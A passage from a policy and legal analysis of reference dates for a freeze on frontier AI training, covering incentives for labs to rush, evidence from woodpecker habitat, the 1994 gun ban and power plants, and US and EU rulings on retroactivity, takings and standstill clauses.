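| Needs only to have a run under way | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.02 | Yes |

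Labs that might or might not finish before the cut-off date are the most tempted to rush. A lab that will almost certainly finish in time, or almost certainly miss the date, gains little by hurrying.

The last row describes a law that protects any run under way on the reference date. A lab could start a small run for $20 million before that date and expand it later. Protecting unfinished runs for Lab B's sake may therefore cause a larger rush than protecting only finished models, unless the law also limits each run to the compute its developer had planned.

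So far Lab B has been certain that the freeze will become law. If it is unsure, it has to pay for haste before it knows whether the bill will pass, so its expected gain falls as passage becomes less likely. Lab B still hurries at a 70 percent chance of passage, when the expected gain is $1.12 billion, but not at 60 percent, when it is $0.96 billion. A bill should therefore cause little rush until it looks likely to pass.

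### How backdating changes the calculation

Lawmakers can weaken Lab B's motive to rush by making it doubt that rushing will help. Let q be the chance that they choose a date too early for Lab B to meet. If the freeze is otherwise certain, Lab B hurries only if (1 − q) × 1.6 > 1, or q < 0.375. If the bill has only a 70 percent chance of passing, q must be below about 0.11, so even a small risk of backdating would stop the rush.

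A vague threat would not stop the lab from starting the $20 million run, because q would have to exceed 0.99 to deter it. When qualifying costs very little, lawmakers have to choose a date that has certainly passed.

If the date has already passed when the sponsors announce it, Lab B has no motive to rush, because nothing it does afterwards can change whether it qualifies. This makes p1 equal to p0, so the gain from rushing is zero. American fishery managers publish "control dates" for much the same reason. This analysis does not address whether courts would let lawmakers backdate a freeze.

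Backdating works less well if labs expect it. If labs learned that sponsors usually pick a date shortly before their announcement, a lab that expected a bill in the spring would rush its work in the winter. The rush should be smaller because the lab would be less sure of the timing, but it wouldn't disappear. Lawmakers could choose a date well before anyone was discussing the bill, but that would leave more ordinary investment unprotected.

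Lawmakers also have to keep to the date. Kaplow warns that if a government regularly promises one policy on transitions and delivers another, people will eventually stop believing its promises. If Lab B has missed a backdated cut-off but thinks there is a chance s that lawmakers will move it to a later date, the gain from hurrying is s × $1.6 billion, and Lab B hurries if s is above 0.625.

In July 2006, under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, the main companies buying soy from the Brazilian Amazon agreed not to buy any grown on land cleared after that month. They later moved the cut-off to July 2008 to match Brazil's revised Forest Code. There were practical reasons for using one date instead of two, but the change meant that farmers who had cleared forest in 2007 could sell to these companies, and that those who had obeyed the first date had given up two years of clearing for nothing. Both groups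 may expect the next cut-off that buyers announce to move too.

Kaplow also compares other forms of relief. Compensation stops the dangerous activity, whereas an exemption lets it continue. A delay is worse still, because new investors can hurry in before the rule takes effect, particularly if the law will then exempt whatever they have built. But if the government paid labs for the models they had on the reference date, they would have as much reason to hurry as before, and the public would be paying for models it couldn't use.

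### What the calculation leaves out

The cost c includes only what Lab B pays to rush. Rushing may also harm the public, and Lab B has little reason to take that harm into account. Worse, dangerous shortcuts can make rushing cheaper. If Lab B saves $0.3 billion by shortening its safety tests, c falls from $1 billion to $0.7 billion, and the probability of backdating has to exceed 0.56 instead of 0.375 to deter Lab B from rushing.

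Legislative staff, lobbyists and the companies they consult may know the date weeks before the public does. A leak would allow a well-connected lab to act while its rivals still thought nothing had changed, so it is important to keep the gap between choosing the date and announcing it short.

The formula also omits factors that could weaken the rush to finish before the date. Frontier labs already race each other, and a lab working nearly as fast as it can has little room to speed up. A lab might also find it cheaper to lobby for a later date than to finish sooner. The formula also treats V as known, although a lab would have to guess how long the freeze would last and how strictly the government would enforce it.

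### Landowners who cut early

The best field evidence comes from pine forests in North Carolina. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage the habitat of an endangered species living on their land, but does not stop them from cutting down trees that might attract one later. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and keeping enough old pines for one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales.

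Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, worked out when an owner would cut trees early. The owner cuts if the chance that woodpeckers will arrive, times the chance that officials will find them, times the income the restrictions would take away, exceeds the cost of cutting before the trees are ready. This is Lab B's formula, with the chance of becoming subject to the rule replacing p1 − p0.

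Lueck and Michael tested it on 1,199 privately owned forest plots that the US Forest Service had surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners had harvested 385 of them. For each plot, they counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, then compared harvests, adjusting for the age, species and value of the trees and the type of owner.

Owners near many woodpeckers cut their timber more often. The estimated chance that a 50-year-old stand would be harvested over the period was 44.1 percent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 percent with 171. The average age at harvest was about 3.3 years lower in areas with many colonies than in areas with few. Counting colonies within 10 miles gave similar results, but the effect on the chance of harvest was not statistically significant at 5 miles, perhaps because some of those owners were already under restrictions and couldn't cut.

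Lueck and Michael think the average of 3.3 years more likely reflects a few owners changing their plans drastically than every owner cutting slightly early. One landowner, Ben Cone, began cutting his pines at 40 years instead of 80. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of suitable forest, potentially enough for 25 to 76 colonies. The main local population had 371 colonies in 1990.

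The comparison is observational, so land near woodpeckers may differ in ways the survey didn't record. But *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang, 2004) also found that landowners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear the whole stand when they did.

The effect seems to have faded later. In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. The rules had become milder by then. In 1992, officials drafted guidelines that roughly halved the land an owner had to protect for each colony, and from 1995 owners who maintained an agreed number of woodpeckers could get a promise of no further restrictions. These changes correspond to a lower V in the Lab B example. The timing fits the idea that milder rules reduced early cutting, though other things also changed in the 1990s.

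A wetlands case was measured less carefully but looks more like an announced freeze, because regulators gave landowners notice and left them free to act on it. After North Carolina regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

### Gun makers before the 1994 ban

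The US ban on "assault weapons" shows what can happen when the reference date is the day of enactment and the debate is public. The law banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, but exempted everything made before 13 September 1994, the day it was enacted.

Manufacturers increased production before the US ban on assault weapons took effect in 1994. They made more than twice as many of these guns that year as in an average year from 1989 to 1993, according to *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study for the US Justice Department. Prices rose by 50 percent or more during the congressional debate, because dealers and collectors expected guns exempt from the ban to become valuable.

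Many of them were wrong. Prices had fallen almost to their earlier level by late 1995 or early 1996, because so many exempt guns were available, along with legal models that differed only slightly. As in the fourth row of Lab B's table, protected status was worth less because so many others had it.

Despite the rush, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17 to 72 percent after the ban in the cities that Koper and colleagues examined. But criminals used other guns with large magazines as often as before or more often, at least through the late 1990s. The researchers attributed this to the large stock of exempt magazines, about 25 million in 1995. Importers brought in another 4.7 million by 2000, all supposedly made before the ban.

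A freeze could leave the same gap for imports. If the law protects any model that existed on the reference date, wherever its developer trained it, Lab C could acquire an old foreign model and offer it at home. Regulators would have to decide whether to accept a foreign company's word about the model's age.

### Power plants that stayed open

The effects of an exemption can last much longer than the rush to obtain it. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power plants to meet strict pollution standards but exempted existing ones. Shavell reported in 2008 that many of the exempt plants, mostly coal-fired, were still running almost four decades later and produced most of the air pollution from power plants.

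New plants had to install expensive equipment that old plants did not need, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, explain that owners may keep older, dirtier plants in service longer or run them harder, so a law against pollution can increase it in the short run. According to Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke's history of the Clean Air Act, discussed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), the exemption also discouraged companies from updating old plants and building new ones.

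Researchers have since confirmed that such rules delay the replacement of old equipment and raise the cost of reducing pollution, but they have found that pollution increased only in some cases. It is also hard to say how long the plants would have lasted without the exemption, because a coal plant whose construction costs have been paid off is cheap to run under any law.

A freeze would protect old models more thoroughly than the Clean Air Act protected old plants. Power companies could still build a new plant if they paid for pollution controls. Under a strict freeze, nobody could train a replacement for Lab A's model, even one that was both safer and more capable. Lab A would have little commercial pressure to improve its safeguards because its customers would have no better model to switch to.

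### Evidence from AI

The closest case in AI is the purchase of chips ahead of American export controls. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, now needed an export licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter and could not deliver another $2.5 billion worth, but buyers kept the chips that had arrived.

Some of those orders were probably stockpiling, since Chinese companies had seen the United States tighten its controls repeatedly. But DeepSeek's success was also increasing demand, and the sales figures don't separate the two. The episode suggests that a government can't prevent a rush merely by giving no notice of a particular rule, because buyers who have learned to expect restrictions will act before any announcement.

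There is no sound evidence that labs rushed to release models in the weeks before 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Releasing it a week earlier would have given OpenAI until August 2027 to comply, unless GPT-5 counted as a version of an older model and already had that deadline. Labs also release models so often that a small change in timing would be hard to detect. Releasing before the EU's date gained a lab only extra time for paperwork, so the lack of a visible rush is weak evidence of what labs would do before a freeze.

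### How far the findings apply to a few large labs

The field studies found effects in the same direction, but their estimates of the size don't apply to AI developers. The rise of 6.8 percentage points in the chance of harvest is an average over many landowners. Only five to ten American developers are at the frontier, so an average may not be meaningful, and a single lab that behaved like Ben Cone could raise the frontier for everyone. That would also raise any ceiling based on the best model at the reference date.

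AI labs would also rush differently from landowners and gun makers. A landowner can have trees cut in weeks, and gun makers evidently had room to double their output, but a lab can't double its stock of advanced chips in six months. To finish a model sooner, it would have to take computing power away from customers, smaller experiments or safety research. However, a lab needs to finish only one model before the date, because it can then run as many copies of that protected model as its chips allow, whereas gun makers had to manufacture every exempt gun in time.

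Labs probably see a rule coming sooner than most landowners do. They employ lobbyists, read drafts and sometimes help write them, so a reference date set at a bill's introduction may be too late to surprise them.

Frontier AI developers are easier to watch because there are so few of them. Officials could ask ten companies to report their current and planned training runs as soon as lawmakers began serious work on a freeze, whereas they could never have inspected every pine forest in North Carolina. A lab that then started an unplanned run, or moved a release forward by three months, would have to explain why.

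## Court rulings on withdrawing protection from existing activity

A cut-off that has already passed when lawmakers announce it removes the motive to rush only if courts uphold it. Labs would also want to know whether lawmakers who exempt a model today can revoke the exemption later. No court has ruled on either question for a freeze on AI training. The rulings described here concern matters such as harassment claims, hot dog carts, eagle feathers and building plots, so applying them to Labs A, B and C is inference.

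### What makes a law retroactive

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf quit her job at a Texas factory in January 1986 after a co-worker repeatedly harassed her. The trial judge found that she had been harassed but that the harassment had not forced her to quit. He awarded her nothing, because the law then offered no damages for harassment alone. In November 1991, while her appeal was pending, the President signed a new Civil Rights Act that allowed such damages, and she asked the courts to apply it to her case.

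The Supreme Court refused to apply the 1991 Act to earlier conduct. It held that judges must first check whether Congress expressly said which past events a law covers. If Congress did not, they ask whether applying the law would impair rights someone had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. If it would, they presume that Congress did not intend the law to apply. Congress had put expressly retroactive wording in a similar bill in 1990, which the President vetoed partly because of that wording, and the 1991 Act did not include it.

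A freeze with an early reference date would usually not be retroactive in this sense. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a law isn't retroactive merely because it upsets people's plans, and gave the example of a gambling ban that harms someone who has already started building a casino. Lab B, with its half-finished run, is in a similar position. With a reference date of 1 January 2027, the freeze would not penalize the training Lab B began that April. It would only deny Lab B an exception once the ban took effect.

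State courts reason similarly. The Minnesota House Research Department's *Retroactivity of Statutes* (2005) describes a divorce case in which a court applied new child support guidelines to a couple who had filed before the guidelines took effect. Applying them was not retroactive because no right to support existed until the final decree.

Fining Lab B for every month it had trained since January would be different, because it would create new liability for past conduct. Congress would have to state expressly that the fine covered those months, and the fine would also have to satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The Court called the constitutional limits on retroactive civil laws "modest". It said one legitimate reason for such laws is to stop people from getting around a new statute just before it passes, which is also the main reason to backdate a freeze.

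Tax cases suggest how far back Congress can apply a new law. In October 1986, Congress created a tax deduction for estates that sold company shares to an employee ownership plan. Carlton, an executor, bought shares that December, sold them to such a plan two days later, and saved the estate about $2.5 million. A year later, Congress limited the deduction to shares the dead person had owned, and applied the change from October 1986. The Supreme Court upheld this in *United States v. Carlton* (1994), even though Carlton had relied on the original wording, because Congress had acted promptly and reached back only a modest distance. In *Nationsbank of Texas Na v. United States*, a federal appeals court likewise rejected constitutional objections to a retroactive estate tax provision.

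There is a limit to how far back a law can reach, though the justices have not agreed on its legal basis. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), they struck down a charge for retired miners' health care that Congress had imposed in 1992 on a company that had left coal mining in 1965. A freeze that reached back six months would probably be closer to Carlton's case, even if it included a civil charge for that period.

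### Criminal penalties for training and for possession

Limits on retroactive laws are much stricter in criminal law, because the Constitution forbids ex post facto laws. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Connecticut law that reopened a dispute over a will, and the Court has since read the ban as covering only penal laws. According to the encyclopedia article *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)*, legislatures may not punish an act that was legal at the time, increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed, or remove a defence that was available when the accused acted.

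Congress could not imprison Lab A's executives for lawfully training a model in 2026, or Lab B's for starting a run in April 2027. The bill was public by then, but a pending bill doesn't make anything illegal. Stating clearly that the law applies retroactively would not change this. Calling the penalty civil might not either, since judges also consider whether it works as a punishment.

Punishing someone for keeping a model is legally different from punishing them for having built it. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a sheriff seized liquor that a Georgia man had lawfully bought before the state banned possession of it. The Supreme Court held that Georgia was punishing him for keeping the liquor after the ban applied, not for having acquired it. By the same reasoning, the Sanders-Casar ban on possession could cover a model that Lab A finished years earlier. Lab A would need a fair chance to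 comply, so a law that took effect overnight would be easier to challenge in court than one that gave owners three months to delete or surrender their copies.

A threshold for total compute creates an intermediate case. Suppose Lab B has used 6 × 10^24 operations on a training run when a criminal ban on runs above 10^25 takes effect, and it then uses another 5 × 10^24. The run passes the threshold only if the earlier, legal training counts. A court would probably allow the prosecution, because Lab B completed the offence after the ban began. American courts have accepted similar reasoning in racketeering cases, where an act after the law took effect can complete a pattern of crimes that began before it. Drafters could avoid the dispute by forbidding any further training of a model that is expected to pass the threshold.

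### Exempting the old but not the new

Lab C would mainly complain of unequal treatment, since Lab A would be allowed to keep selling a model that Lab C was not allowed to match. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976). In August 1972, New Orleans banned pushcart food vendors from the French Quarter, except those who had worked there continuously for at least eight years before 1 January 1972. Two vendors qualified, a hot dog seller and an ice cream seller who had each worked there for at least 20 years. Another vendor, who had worked there for two years, sued.

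An appeals court struck down the exemption. It objected that the city had created a protected monopoly and had no reason to think that long-established vendors would suit the Quarter's traditions better than anyone else. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that an economic regulation needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and that legislators may deal with a problem one step at a time. In the Court's view, the city could reasonably think that newer vendors had relied less on being able to stay, and that the two old ones had become part of the area's charm.

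The cut-off date preceded the ordinance by eight months, and vendors had to have started by 1 January 1964 to meet it, so nobody could have rushed to qualify. But the vendor who sued complained only of unequal treatment, so the court did not decide whether backdating is lawful in general.

Lab C would probably lose a similar case. Lab A has relied on its model for months or a few years rather than 20, but its customers rely on the model too. Congress could also rationally prevent additional dangerous models before dealing with existing ones. If Congress may proceed step by step in this way, it may also end Lab A's exemption later.

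The Court warned that stricter rules may apply when another part of the Constitution is involved. Law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) lists the First Amendment among the grounds on which developers may challenge data center moratoria. If a judge treated training or releasing a model as protected speech, the government would need better reasons for its choice of date than New Orleans did. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects either activity.

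### A closed list of companies

The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that single out people for punishment without a trial. A freeze that applied only to companies at the frontier on 1 July 2027 might affect six easily identified firms. They could argue that Congress had effectively listed them by name for punishment.

A law can single out people or companies without being an unconstitutional punishment. In 1977, the Supreme Court upheld a law that took control of former President Nixon's papers, finding that it did not punish him. In 2024, a federal appeals court rejected the claim that a law naming TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, was a punishment. It concluded that Congress was protecting national security. A freeze based on evidence about dangerous models would have a similar defence, but speeches by its sponsors about punishing particular companies would weaken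 that defence.

Lawmakers can also reduce the risk by giving companies a way to get off the list. In 1984, the Court upheld a law that denied student aid to men who had not registered for the draft, partly because they could still register and get the aid. A company can't change what it was doing on 1 July 2027, but the law could release any company that met certain safety standards or gave up frontier work. The law would then look less like a punishment for past conduct.

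The objection is even weaker if the freeze applies to anyone who trains above a stated limit, because the restricted group remains open to new members. A list of companies that may continue falls in between, since it burdens everyone who isn't on it, including firms that don't exist yet.

### Work under way when a moratorium begins

American land-use law gives more protection to half-finished projects. Under the doctrine of vested rights, a developer who has made enough progress before the rules change may finish under the old ones. According to the law firm Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, rights vest in some states when a developer submits a complete application or receives a permit, while other states also require substantial spending in good-faith reliance on an official approval.

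A current example is a land company's plan to build a 750-megawatt data center in Chatham County, North Carolina. Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company had until 5:30 p.m. on 29 October 2025 to show the electric utility that the site had the right zoning, or lose its place in the queue for power. The county issued a "zoning interpretation" that day and confirmed the next day that the project needed no special permit. On 11 February 2026, it adopted a moratorium. Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes the moratorium as time to study the effects of data centers and suitable standards.

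Eco TIP West argued that the October document was a development permit that gave the developer a vested right, and that it had already spent over $11 million in reliance on this and other approvals. In September, a state judge exempted the project from the one-year ban (Beck, 2026, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*). The decision sets no national rule because it came from one trial judge in a state whose statutes protect projects that already have permits.

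Even so, the Chatham case quickly influenced other officials. Forsyth County's commissioners voted 5-2 against a six-month moratorium after their attorney pointed to the case and advised them to set money aside for a lawsuit, according to WFAE's *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (2026). The commissioner who had drafted the moratorium replied that it would apply only to new proposals, which should have answered most of the objection but did not persuade the board.

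Developers can sometimes get a moratorium lifted without winning in court. Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026) describes a developer that had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on a project before a Texas county imposed a one-year ban. The developer sued for $100 million, and the county rescinded the ban two weeks after adopting it. WilmerHale explains that the suit rested on the county's lack of zoning powers, and that the developer dropped it in return for $100,000 in legal fees. But in *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, Monterose (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a Tennessee developer's challenge, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about which property interest it was claiming.

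New York chose its cut-off more carefully. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul paused certain environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the order exempts applications that state officials had deemed complete before that day and holds all others, including those already filed. A developer who heard a rumour on 13 July could not have escaped the pause by filing overnight. But an applicant could lose its place because officials were slow. The order has no fixed end date, although the governor expects the pause to last about a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

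The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) about its 150-day moratorium says that data centers already in operation may keep running and that projects exempt under state law may proceed.

Lab B would have trouble relying on the doctrine to protect its training run. Nobody needs a permit to train a model, so Lab B has no official approval like Eco TIP's October letter and could argue only that the run was legal when it began. State rules on vested rights also don't bind Congress. A federal ban on building data centers could therefore stop projects that state law protects, and their owners would have to seek compensation under the US Constitution.

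A freeze could create such rights by accident. If labs must register their runs in a dated inventory, Lab B may later argue that the government approved its run by accepting the registration. Drafters should state in the law that registration is a record and not a permit.

### Banning the sale of what people already own

The clearest American precedent for cutting back an exemption is the Supreme Court's decision in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). Federal law banned killing, possessing or selling eagles and certain other birds. People could keep and transport feathers obtained before the law protected the birds, but could not sell them. Traders in Native American artifacts, two of whom had faced prosecution for sales, argued that the government had taken their property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires.

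The Court ruled against the traders, reasoning that ownership is a bundle of rights and that destroying one of them doesn't necessarily take the whole bundle. The traders could still keep their artifacts, give them away, leave them to their heirs or charge people to see them. The Court gave little weight to lost future profits because they are hard to predict. It also relied on cases from the 1920s in which brewers and distillers could no longer sell stock they had made before Prohibition laws took effect.

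Congress had a practical reason to include old feathers. Nobody can reliably tell when a feather was taken, so sellers could pass off new ones as old. The traders replied that experts could date the finished artifacts, but the Court held that Congress was free to choose the more convenient rule. Courts still follow the decision. In *United States v. Timothy P. Kornwolf*, the appeals court applied *Allard* to a man who, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, sold a dance shield with eight golden eagle feathers to an undercover agent for $7,000 in 1999.

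Congress could therefore probably stop Lab A from selling access to its model, without paying compensation, if Lab A could keep the weights and use them for another purpose, such as safety research. The comparison with feathers is imperfect because a feather on display keeps its value, while a model that customers can't use may soon be worth very little. Lab A could also prove its model's age with a registered hash much more easily than a trader could prove a feather's. This second difference weakens the argument about evasion, but the Court's deference to Congress suggests that the difference would not decide the case.

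An order to delete or surrender the weights would be harder to defend. The ruling in *Allard* depended on the owners keeping their property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The government would very likely have to pay if it confiscated Lab A's weights for its own use. It is less clear whether it would have to pay for ordering their deletion, because it would gain nothing from the deletion, and in *Samuels* the liquor's owner got no compensation.

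The Takings Clause governs who bears the cost of a measure, not whether the measure may go ahead. Congress could therefore revoke Lab A's exemption and compensate it for the loss. Express promises to keep an exemption, including those in treaties, raise separate questions.

### A long pause as a taking

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a temporary ban on building requires compensation. Construction around Lake Tahoe was washing nutrients into the water and feeding algae that clouded it. The agency banned almost all building on the most sensitive land while it worked on a plan. It missed its deadlines, and the ban ran in two stages for 32 months, from August 1981 to April 1984. Those who sued included about 400 people who had bought empty lots, mostly to build a home someday.

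In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners asked the U.S. Supreme Court to rule that any ban on all economic use of land requires compensation, however short it is. The Court had applied such a rule to a permanent loss of all the land's value in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), but it refused, by six votes to three, to extend the rule to temporary bans. It held that whether a moratorium is a taking depends on the circumstances, including its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The majority worried that if pauses became too expensive, owners would hurry to build before planners could finish their work. It also suggested that moratoria of more than a year deserve special skepticism.

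The lot owners had a weak case on the facts because people in the area waited 25 years on average between buying a lot and building on it, so 32 months was about a ninth of the usual wait. A lab is much more sensitive to delay. If Lab A's model would earn nearly all its revenue within 18 months of release, a 32-month pause would permanently destroy its commercial value. Lab A could argue that a pause described as temporary was in effect permanent.

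That argument is reasonable, but in *Lucas* the Court distinguished land from personal property, whose owners should expect that new regulation may make it worthless. Because model weights and chips are not land, a court would probably weigh all the circumstances, including how strong calls for a freeze were when the lab invested, instead of awarding compensation automatically. The owner of a data center, which is land and buildings, would have a better claim.

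### Legitimate expectations in the European Union

EU courts rarely let a new rule change the legal effects of past events, but they normally let it apply to the future effects of an existing situation. If the EU banned the supply of frontier models from April 2028, for example, Lab A would have to withdraw a model it had released in 2026, but its earlier sales would remain lawful. In *Racke* (Case 98/78, 1979), the Court of Justice held that a measure may take effect before its publication only in exceptional cases, when its purpose requires it and lawmakers duly respect legitimate expectations. For criminal penalties, Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has much the same effect as the American ban on ex post facto laws.

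A company can still object that the authorities led it to expect continued protection. In *Plantanol* (C-201/08, 2009), Germany had exempted biofuels from fuel tax until the end of 2009. From January 2007, it withdrew the exemption for biofuel blended with fossil fuel and introduced quotas instead. Plantanol, which sold fuel containing vegetable oil, argued that it was entitled to the remaining three years of the exemption.

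The Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't generally prevent a state from ending an exemption before the promised date, even without exceptional circumstances. A company can't rely on an expectation if a prudent and well-informed business would have foreseen the change. The German law had provided for regular reviews of the exemption, with adjustments if necessary, which made a change easier to foresee. The Court left the final assessment to the German court, but added that lawmakers must take account of businesses' particular situations and adapt new rules for them where appropriate.

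*Plantanol* suggests that an exemption may be withdrawn early even when its end date is written into the law. If the EU had decided in 2026 to make older general-purpose models comply before 2 August 2027, their providers could have cited the date in Article 111, but the date alone would not have won the case. A review clause in a freeze would make later changes easier to defend. Lab B would have a weaker claim than Plantanol, because no law had guaranteed that it could finish its run. Giving Lab B time to wind down the run would still help the government show that it had considered the lab's position.

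### Equal treatment in the European Union

*Arcelor* (C-127/07, 2008) is the closest European counterpart to *Dukes*. The EU's emissions trading scheme required steelmakers to hold permits for their carbon dioxide emissions but excluded the chemical and aluminium industries. The steelmaker Arcelor argued that this was unequal treatment. The Court of Justice agreed that the industries were in comparable positions and that the scheme put steelmakers at a disadvantage, so the EU had to justify the difference.

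The Court accepted that lawmakers could begin with a limited number of industries because the scheme was new and complicated. Including chemicals would have added about 34,000 plants to a scheme that covered about 10,000. Non-ferrous metals such as aluminium emitted about 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, compared with about 175 million for steel. Lawmakers still had to use objective criteria and review the scheme at reasonable intervals.

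This test is more demanding than the one in *Dukes*, where the Supreme Court accepted reasons the city might have had and didn't ask for figures. Lab C would have a better chance in the EU's court in Luxembourg than in the US Supreme Court. To defend a reference date, the EU might show that the date was the last day for which inspectors had reliable records, or that Lab A's withdrawal would disrupt hospitals and other customers. It would struggle to defend a date it couldn't give a reason for, or an exemption it never reviewed.

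### How the rulings apply to the labs

The table separates settled law from inference for several things a freeze might do.

| Measure | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Imprison people for training that was legal at the time | Settled: forbidden | Settled: forbidden |
| Fine Lab B for training between a backdated reference date and enactment | Settled: Congress must say so expressly. Inference: a modest civil charge for a short period might survive | Settled: allowed only exceptionally. Inference: probably unlawful |
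| Stop Lab B's run once the law is in force | Inference: lawful, probably without compensation | Inference: lawful if Lab B could have foreseen it, and safer with time to wind down |
| Stop Lab A from selling access but let it keep the weights | Inference from *Allard*: lawful, probably without compensation | Inference: lawful as a rule about future sales |
| Make Lab A delete its weights | Settled: a ban on continued possession is not ex post facto. Inference: compensation is uncertain | Inference: courts would ask whether a milder measure would be enough |
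| Exempt Lab A's model but not Lab C's | Settled: economic distinctions need only a rational basis. Inference: lawful unless free speech rules apply | Inference: lawful with objective reasons and regular review |
| Revoke Lab A's exemption later | Inference: lawful for future activity, with the same doubts about compensation | Inference from *Plantanol*: lawful if Lab A could have foreseen it |

Officials' assurances to a lab may matter more in the EU than in the United States. Suppose a regulator writes to Lab B in March 2027 that its planned run will be exempt, and the legislature then chooses an earlier reference date. American courts rarely hold the federal government to an official's mistaken advice. In the EU, a precise assurance from a competent authority can create a legitimate expectation, although a regulator can't normally promise what the legislature will do. Officials in either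 place who talk to labs while a bill is pending would be wise to say in writing that the date may change.

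## Standstill and non-regression clauses: fixed and moving baselines

Congress could probably withdraw Lab A's exemption later, so Lab A would also like a standstill clause, and the public may want a non-regression clause. Each clause guarantees that its beneficiary will be no worse off than before. Both guarantees become ambiguous once lawmakers have changed the rules twice, because "before" could mean the reference date or the day before the latest change.

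Suppose a rule has a strictness of 10 on the reference date. The government relaxes it to 6 and later tightens it to 8.

| Step | Strictness | Limit under a fixed baseline | Limit under a ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference date | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Relaxation | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Tightening | 8 | 10, so the change is allowed | 6, so the change is a breach |

With a fixed baseline, the rule may never be stricter than it was on the reference date. A ratchet lowers that limit to the new level whenever the rule is relaxed.

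A promise to the public instead bars a government from lowering strictness below its level on the reference date or, under a ratchet, below the highest level since. If strictness is 10 on the reference date and the government raises it to 14 and then lowers it to 12, it breaks the ratchet but not the fixed baseline. A government that also promised not to raise strictness above its level on the same date could never change the rule.

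### Turkish nationals and the meaning of "new"

European courts have argued at length about the baseline for standstill clauses in cases brought by Turkish nationals. In 1963, Turkey and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, signed an association agreement meant to introduce free movement gradually. An Additional Protocol of 1970 bars both sides from introducing "any new restrictions" on setting up a business or providing services. Decision No 1/80, a later measure under the agreement, has a similar clause for workers and their families. Neither clause specifies the baseline for deciding whether a restriction is new.

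The first important case involved Abdulnasir Savas, who had overstayed a one-month British visa and gone into business. In *Savas* (C-37/98, 2000), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can rely on the Protocol's clause directly in national courts, but that the clause does not give them a right to set up a business, according to the English judgment in *Kotuk v. Entry Clearance Officer Warsaw*, published by 39 Essex Chambers. Savas could only ask British officials to judge him by rules no stricter than those of 1973, when the Protocol took effect in Britain.

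Two Turkish asylum seekers whose claims Britain had refused brought the next case, *Tum and Dari* (CJEU, Case C-16/05, 2007). They wanted to enter the country to start businesses. The judges applied the clause to rules on admission as well as to rules for people already living in a country, and treated it as a way of choosing which version of the national rules applies. Until the end of 2020, British officials therefore continued to assess Turkish business owners under the 1973 immigration rules.

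The reference date is 1973 for the first nine member states and the date of accession for the rest (EU Law Analysis, 2014). For Austria, it is 1 January 1995, according to the European Migration Network's *National implementation of CJEU case law on the EEC Turkey Association Agreement*.

Before the CJEU's *Staatssecretaris van Justitie gegen F. Toprak, I. Oguz* (2010), the Court had compared new rules with those in force on the reference date. Mr Toprak had married a Dutch citizen in June 2001 and separated from her in April 2004, according to the Turkish Ministry of Labour and Social Security's *F. TOPRAK ve I. OĞUZ Kararı*. After Decision No 1/80 took effect, the Netherlands had made it easier for a foreign spouse to stay after a marriage ended, then made it harder again, though apparently no harder than when the Decision took effect. The Court held that the tightening was still a new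 restriction.

A year later, in *Murat Dereci and Others v Bundesministerium für Inneres* (2011), the CJEU extended this ruling to people setting up businesses. Dereci had entered Austria illegally in 2001, married an Austrian in 2003 and taken over his brother's hairdressing salon. He applied for residence in 2004, when a 1997 law let him do so from inside Austria. That law was milder than the one in force on Austria's reference date. From January 2006, a stricter law required most applicants to apply from abroad and wait there, and the authorities rejected his application.

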